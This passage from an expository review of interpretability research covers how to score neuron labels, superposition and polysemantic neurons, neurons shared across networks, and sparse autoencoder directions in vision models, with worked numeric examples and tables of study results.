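The agent often began with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a topic as narrow as arachnids. It also missed exceptions that applied to only a small part of the inputs. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

These scores are a poor guide to current models, because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the comparison between two ways of marking is still useful. For functions that rearrange text, GPT-4's descriptions passed the three-way test 82% of the time, while the code it wrote to reproduce the same functions was exactly right only 23% of the time. A description can pass a lenient test and still miss important details. Rott Shaham and colleagues later applied the same idea to images when they tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons.

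### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In one published run, the agent examined the road transport function and found that "car" and "bus" scored about 0.98 and "train" only 0.13. It still described the function as responding to ground transport, which is too broad because it includes trains. Labels can also be too narrow, and many common scores penalise only one of these errors.

Suppose that a neuron is active on dogs and nothing else. A test set of 1,000 photographs contains two poodles, two other dogs, four other animals and 992 scenes without animals. The neuron's activation is 1 for each of the four dogs and 0 for everything else. Six common scores then give these results for three possible labels:

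| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | Mean difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| poodle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Recall is the share of activating photographs that fit the label. It is perfect for "animal" because every dog is an animal. Precision is the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the neuron, and it is perfect for "poodle". The mean difference is the average activation on photographs that fit the label minus the average on all others. AUC is again the chance that a photograph that fits the label activates the neuron more than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Both are nearly perfect for "poodle", because the two dogs that aren't poodles have little effect among the 998 other photographs. Only IoU and correlation are clearly lower for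 both labels.

When people check a label against a neuron's top images, as the raters did for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, they measure recall. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also relies on top images, but uses a vision-language model to judge from a neuron's top 20 whether the neuron responds to one feature or several. This method cannot detect a second feature that activates the neuron too weakly to appear among those images.

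Generating images from a label, as *CoSy* does, leads to the opposite problem, because the test can miss labels that are too narrow. The benchmark compares a neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on photographs of random concepts, and reports the AUC and a version of the mean difference. Generated poodles would activate the dog neuron more than almost any of these photographs, so "poodle" would score nearly as well as "dog". The test is better at catching labels that are too broad, such as "animal", because many generated animals would leave the neuron inactive.

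Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for these weaknesses. They started from the correct label for each neuron and a record of which inputs fitted it. In one test they deleted half of the inputs from this record at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other they doubled the record with random inputs, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall both times. The table gives the share of neurons for which it did, averaged over vision and language models:

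| Score | Half deleted | Doubled | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Mean difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100% | 0.76 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

The last column measures how reliably a score ranks correct labels above wrong ones, using neurons whose meaning is known, such as a classifier's outputs. A value of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.

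Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, including on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. They were correlation, IoU, the closely related F1-score, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Most failures involved rare concepts. When a concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the doubled record. The choice of images also matters, because even correlation failed when top-activating inputs made up half the sample.

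A score that passes the tests can still be unreliable in some ways. Cosine similarity, for example, depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. Any score will also be too favourable if it is computed on the same images that a program used to choose the label, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate images. This advice rests on a parallel with machine learning, which *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) develops. Labelling reverses training, because it searches for a concept that fits a given neuron instead of a network that fits given concepts. The paper uses this parallel to derive guarantees about when a label is trustworthy.

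### How well current labels predict activations

Measuring correlation with human judgements is expensive because people have to check the label against every image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that checking one label for one neuron costs about $600 with three raters per image. Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images. At that rate, a single rater in the example with 1,000 photographs would wrongly mark about 130 as containing dogs, when only four do.

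The researchers made two changes that together lowered the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720. First, they mostly showed raters images on which the neuron was very active and in which SigLIP, a model that matches images with text like CLIP, found the concept. They then weighted the answers to correct for this choice. Second, they took into account how rare a concept is when combining the raters' votes. If a concept appears in 1% of images and each rater is wrong 13% of the time, two votes out of three in favour mean only a 6% chance that the concept is present, though a majority vote would accept it. Three votes out of three raise the chance to 75%.

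Linear Explanations performed best overall on the two vision models in the study, ahead of recent methods that use large language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat", so a description can include several meanings. The comparison favors methods that fit the whole range of activations, because correlation measures that fit. Oikarinen and Weng had also developed Linear Explanations themselves.

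Zaigrajew and colleagues report both kinds of score for LINE, the method from 2026 that searches for labels with the help of an image generator. They tested 100 neurons in each network. For the correlations, they used SigLIP to measure how well each photograph fits the label:

| Network and training images | LINE, AUC | LINE, correlation | CLIP-Dissect, correlation | Describe-and-Dissect, correlation |
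|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.007 | – |
| DINOv3, its own collection | 0.94 | 0.032 | 0.009 | – |

The table omits Describe-and-Dissect's results for the two transformers because a bug in its code affected them.

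Even at the highest correlation, 0.081, the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Some of the shortfall may come from SigLIP, whose similarity values are a rough measure of whether a photograph contains something. One short label also cannot describe everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. The AUC of 0.97 for the same labels shows only that LINE usually finds something that activates a neuron strongly. Most of what the neuron does on ordinary photographs remains unexplained.

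## Single neurons compared with directions

A short label may explain little of a neuron's activity because the network does not represent each concept with its own neuron. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the neurons in their sample polysemantic, and the word lists for CLIP's neurons often mix unrelated things, such as yachts and convertibles. Some researchers therefore describe weighted combinations of neurons, called directions, instead of single neurons.

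### Why networks spread concepts over neurons

The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles about how neural networks work, distinguishes two ways to represent something with several neurons, composition and superposition. In composition, a network might represent a red car with a neuron for red and a neuron for cars, so each neuron keeps a clear meaning. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

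As a small example, take a layer with only two neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, whose output must tell the next layer about cats, cars and kites:

| Image contains | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Cat: $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1-n_2)$ | Car: $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-n_1)$ | Kite: $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

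The first neuron responds to cats and kites, and the second to cars and kites. The next layer can still recover all three features, as the last three columns show, if they rarely occur together. It wrongly detects a kite when a cat appears next to a car. But if cats and cars each appear independently in 1% of images, this happens in only one image in 10,000.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that a network with more features than neurons benefits when features share neurons. Spreading information across neurons also helps protect it from noise, such as dropout, which switches off a random share $D$ of the neurons during training. Without redundancy, only $(1-D)^N$ of the information survives $N$ such layers, which is 11% for $D = 0.2$ and ten layers. A redundant, error-correcting code can in principle preserve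 80%.

Neuron 359 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer is polysemantic. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, so the next layer cannot distinguish between them from this neuron's output alone. Olah and colleagues identified it as a "double curve" detector in 2020, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that it was a case of superposition.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained networks

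Neurons that recur across networks are evidence that single neurons are worth describing, because two networks that mixed features arbitrarily would probably mix them differently. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in three networks that generate images and five that take images as input, including a ResNet-50 classifier, CLIP and transformers trained without labels.

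The researchers had a generator make 1,600 images and gave these to the other networks. They resized the activation maps to a common grid and compared every neuron $j$ in the generator with every neuron $k$ in another network:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,p}\frac{a_j(i,p)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{b_k(i,p)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This is the correlation between the activations $a_j$ and $b_k$ over all $N$ combinations of image $i$ and position $p$. Each neuron's mean and standard deviation are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The researchers kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. To find neurons common to several networks, they selected the generator neurons that had a partner in all of them, then grouped those with similar maps.

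This typically produced around 50 shared concepts for a set of images, far fewer than the tens of thousands of neurons in a single vision transformer. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included the fish and the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

Dravid and colleagues also used the matched neurons to edit pictures. They changed a neuron's activation map and searched for a generator input that would reproduce the changed map. Lowering one or two maps emptied a glass of beer or removed the food from a plate, and raising one gave a dog a visible tongue. Shifting all the matched maps sideways moved the whole object. They could also take the maps that a photograph of a dog produced in one network and use them to make a cat generator draw a cat in the same pose.

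These edits support the matches, because changing a map changes the content it seems to track. They are weaker evidence that the neuron produces this content, because the search alters the generator's whole input and therefore changes many other neurons. When the researchers changed the neurons directly in large generators, the images had visible flaws. Correlation can also be misleading. In one picture, the matched "tongue" neurons were active where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue was not visible.

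*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* repeated the search in 2026 with larger models and a stricter rule: two neurons matched only if each was the other's best match. Shuffling the positions in one model's activation maps left only about 20 to 100 matches, so chance does not explain the results. In vision models with 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, the number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has only about five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about two-thirds.

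The study explains this with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. Let $s_r$ measure how strongly the $r$-th most important feature dominates its best neuron, compared with everything else mixed into that neuron. If importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, the network solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

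where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron even cleaner brings little benefit. The solution is

$$s_r = \max\!\left(0,\ \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1\right)$$

and the cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$, for example, the 10th feature gets a value of 99, the 50th gets 3, and the 100th and all later ones get 0. A larger network therefore has more clean neurons, and its most important features become cleaner still, but an even larger number of minor features remain mixed together.

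The derivation assumes superposition, so its fit to the counts is not independent evidence for superposition. But it also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, and they did. The share that GPT-5.4 judged to respond to a single feature rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the others. The number of matches also grew with model size, except in DINOv3, where it followed no clear trend, perhaps because DINOv3's training constrains the intermediate layers.

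### What the nonlinearity does to the neuron basis

Szegedy and colleagues made the first argument for studying directions when they claimed that random combinations of neurons look as meaningful as single neurons. The result of the rotation test counts against that claim, and it may occur because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

Take two neurons with pre-activations $z = (1, -1)$. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If a rotation $Q$ by 45 degrees mixes the pre-activations first, they become (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns them into (0, 0). Rotating back cannot recover the 1, so in general

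$$Q^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Qz) \neq \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

Rotating activations after ReLU, as the rotation test does, doesn't cause this harm. The neurons are therefore the directions along which the network can apply a threshold, which could lead training to align features with them. Dravid and colleagues also compared activations after the nonlinearity, because these gave more distinct maps.

This reason does not apply to the individual elements of a transformer's residual stream, which have no separate nonlinearity. Even where it does apply, a neuron can have more than one meaning, because the sum that enters the ReLU can contain evidence for both cats and kites.

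### Curve detectors found with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions that may fit a layer's features better than its neurons do. It rewrites the layer's activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant vector. There are usually more directions than neurons. In the simplest version, training minimises the error plus a penalty on activity:

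$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with two neurons, a kite produces the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild this from the cat direction (1, 0) and the car direction (0, 1), with a total activity of 2. A separate kite direction of length 1, (0.71, 0.71), needs an activity of only 1.41, so the penalty is lower when kites have their own direction.

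Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the branch that contains the curve detectors and had eight times as many directions as neurons. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at several orientations that had no curve neuron. Gorton confirmed this with drawings like those in *Curve Detectors*, so the finding does not rest on top-activating images alone.

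The autoencoder also split neurons that seemed to have mixed meanings. It split neuron 359, the double curve detector, mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the direction for both curves weakened and the other two grew stronger. An autoencoder receives only the layer's activations, so it can separate the two curves only if other neurons respond to them differently. It also split a neuron that responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

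Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. A later experiment on all of mixed3b's branches found that many features spread across several of them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the curve branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports examples of features that spread across layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer would capture only in part.

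Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to the vectors of individual patches, and argues that an explanation should allow controlled experiments and precise changes to the model's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, researchers gave a blank white image to LLaVA, which receives its images through CLIP, and asked for a love poem. As they raised the activity of a "pencil" direction in CLIP further, the poem turned from love to pencils. When they lowered a "knife" direction, the model's description of a photograph left out the knives but still mentioned the strawberries beside them.

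A neuron can also be split without an autoencoder. Bu and Gandelsman pair neurons in CLIP with attention heads, which divides each neuron's contribution according to the head it passes through next.

### Comparisons with neurons

The same study of CLIP compared learned directions with the model's original units. It scored each one by the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly, so a unit that responds only to koalas scores high. In each of the five layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best learned direction scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when there were no more directions than original units.

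Two problems weaken this comparison. The original units were elements of the residual stream or of CLIP's final output, which lack their own nonlinearity, so the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons. The score also gives an advantage to units that are usually inactive, because it rescales each unit's values to run from 0 to 1 and uses them to weight the images. If a unit varies evenly around zero, an ordinary image gets a weight of about a half, and the score approaches the average similarity of unrelated images. A direction that is zero for most images gives those images no weight.

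The study also compared the score with the judgments of 71 people, who saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the more focused set. They agreed with the score 79% of the time. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images look, but the comparison does not test whether people understand directions better than neurons.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with learned directions more directly in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, by having people judge both in convolutional networks. They found that studying neurons alone can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

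Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task that Borowski and Zimmermann had used to test neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what excites it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating references helped them rule out the wrong answer. In the original study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so the transformer scored further above its new baseline than the ResNet did.

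Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without a wrong answer to rule out. Participants saw a direction's top images, with heatmaps of the active regions, and a synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people and directions from six transformers:

| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
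|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| Base classifier | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |

People could often predict where a direction would be active, but how well they did depended on the model. Their scores were lower for all four general-purpose models than for the base classifier, which is the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores in the table, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The study did not include neurons for comparison, so it cannot show that directions are easier to understand than neurons.

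### Objections to sparse autoencoders

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the directions have clear meanings. The researchers tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. A captioning model described each square of a 4-by-4 grid over an image. A language model used the captions and activations from five images to guess what a direction responded to, then predicted the direction's activations in ten other images. The average correlation between the predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

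The researchers also computed several other measures of quality, including the score from the CLIP study. That score did not correlate with how well the language model predicted activations, so an autoencoder can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In a survey, 16 people did the same task as the language model for two directions, "branches" and "water". Their average correlations were 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model.

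The low scores are only partly evidence against sparse autoencoders themselves, because the captions lose visual detail and some of the autoencoders were hardly sparse, with about half their directions active at each patch. The sparsest type, which used less than 1% of its directions at a time, had the best average correlation, about 0.35. However, the test may be too generous, because half of its images were strongly activating ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues had found correlation unreliable on such a mixture. Like Colin and colleagues' 2026 study, the test did not compare directions with neurons.

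Another objection is that the directions depend on how the autoencoder was trained. A network has a fixed set of neurons, but researchers choose the number of directions and the strength of the penalty. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several recent studies that found learned features unstable or fragile, and others that found them more interpretable than neurons. An unstable direction can still help control a model, but it is a poor candidate for a basic part of the network.

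Features can also split further when the settings change, as the double curve direction did under a stronger penalty. It is often unclear where the splitting should stop. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* points out that a unit for cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. Curves raise a similar problem because their orientation varies continuously, so there is no correct number of curve detectors. Some researchers therefore argue that certain concepts occupy a region with several dimensions instead of a single direction.

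The directions also leave part of the activity unexplained. In CLIP's last layer, an autoencoder reproduced 31.3% of the variance with one direction per image, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50, but using more directions made each one less specific. Better reconstruction does not guarantee clear meanings. Chiaburu and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced at least 89% of the variance, but the language model still predicted most of their directions poorly.

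### Encoded absence along a direction

Directions can also encode absences. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition by replacing the neuron's output with the activity along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$a_v(x) = \langle v, z(x)\rangle$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of the layer's pre-activations for image $x$. The direction encodes the absence of concept $c$ in that image if

$$a_v(x \text{ with } c) < a_v(x \text{ without } c)$$

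In the example with two neurons, if the values in the table are pre-activations, the direction $v = (0.71, -0.71)$ gives $a_v = 0.71$ for a cat. Adding a car lowers $a_v$ to 0, so the direction encodes the absence of cars, even though the car lowers neither neuron's value. To find what suppresses a direction in a real network, researchers can search for the image that minimizes $a_v$, as they do for a neuron.

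However, the sign of a direction is partly a convention. Reversing $v$ reverses the inequality, so if one direction encodes the absence of cars, its opposite responds to their presence. The sign of a ReLU neuron is fixed, because the network passes on its positive values and discards the negative ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on activations after ReLU would miss any suppression that ReLU had removed. Hesse and colleagues did not search ImageNet classifiers for directions that encode absences, so it is unknown how often learned directions do this.
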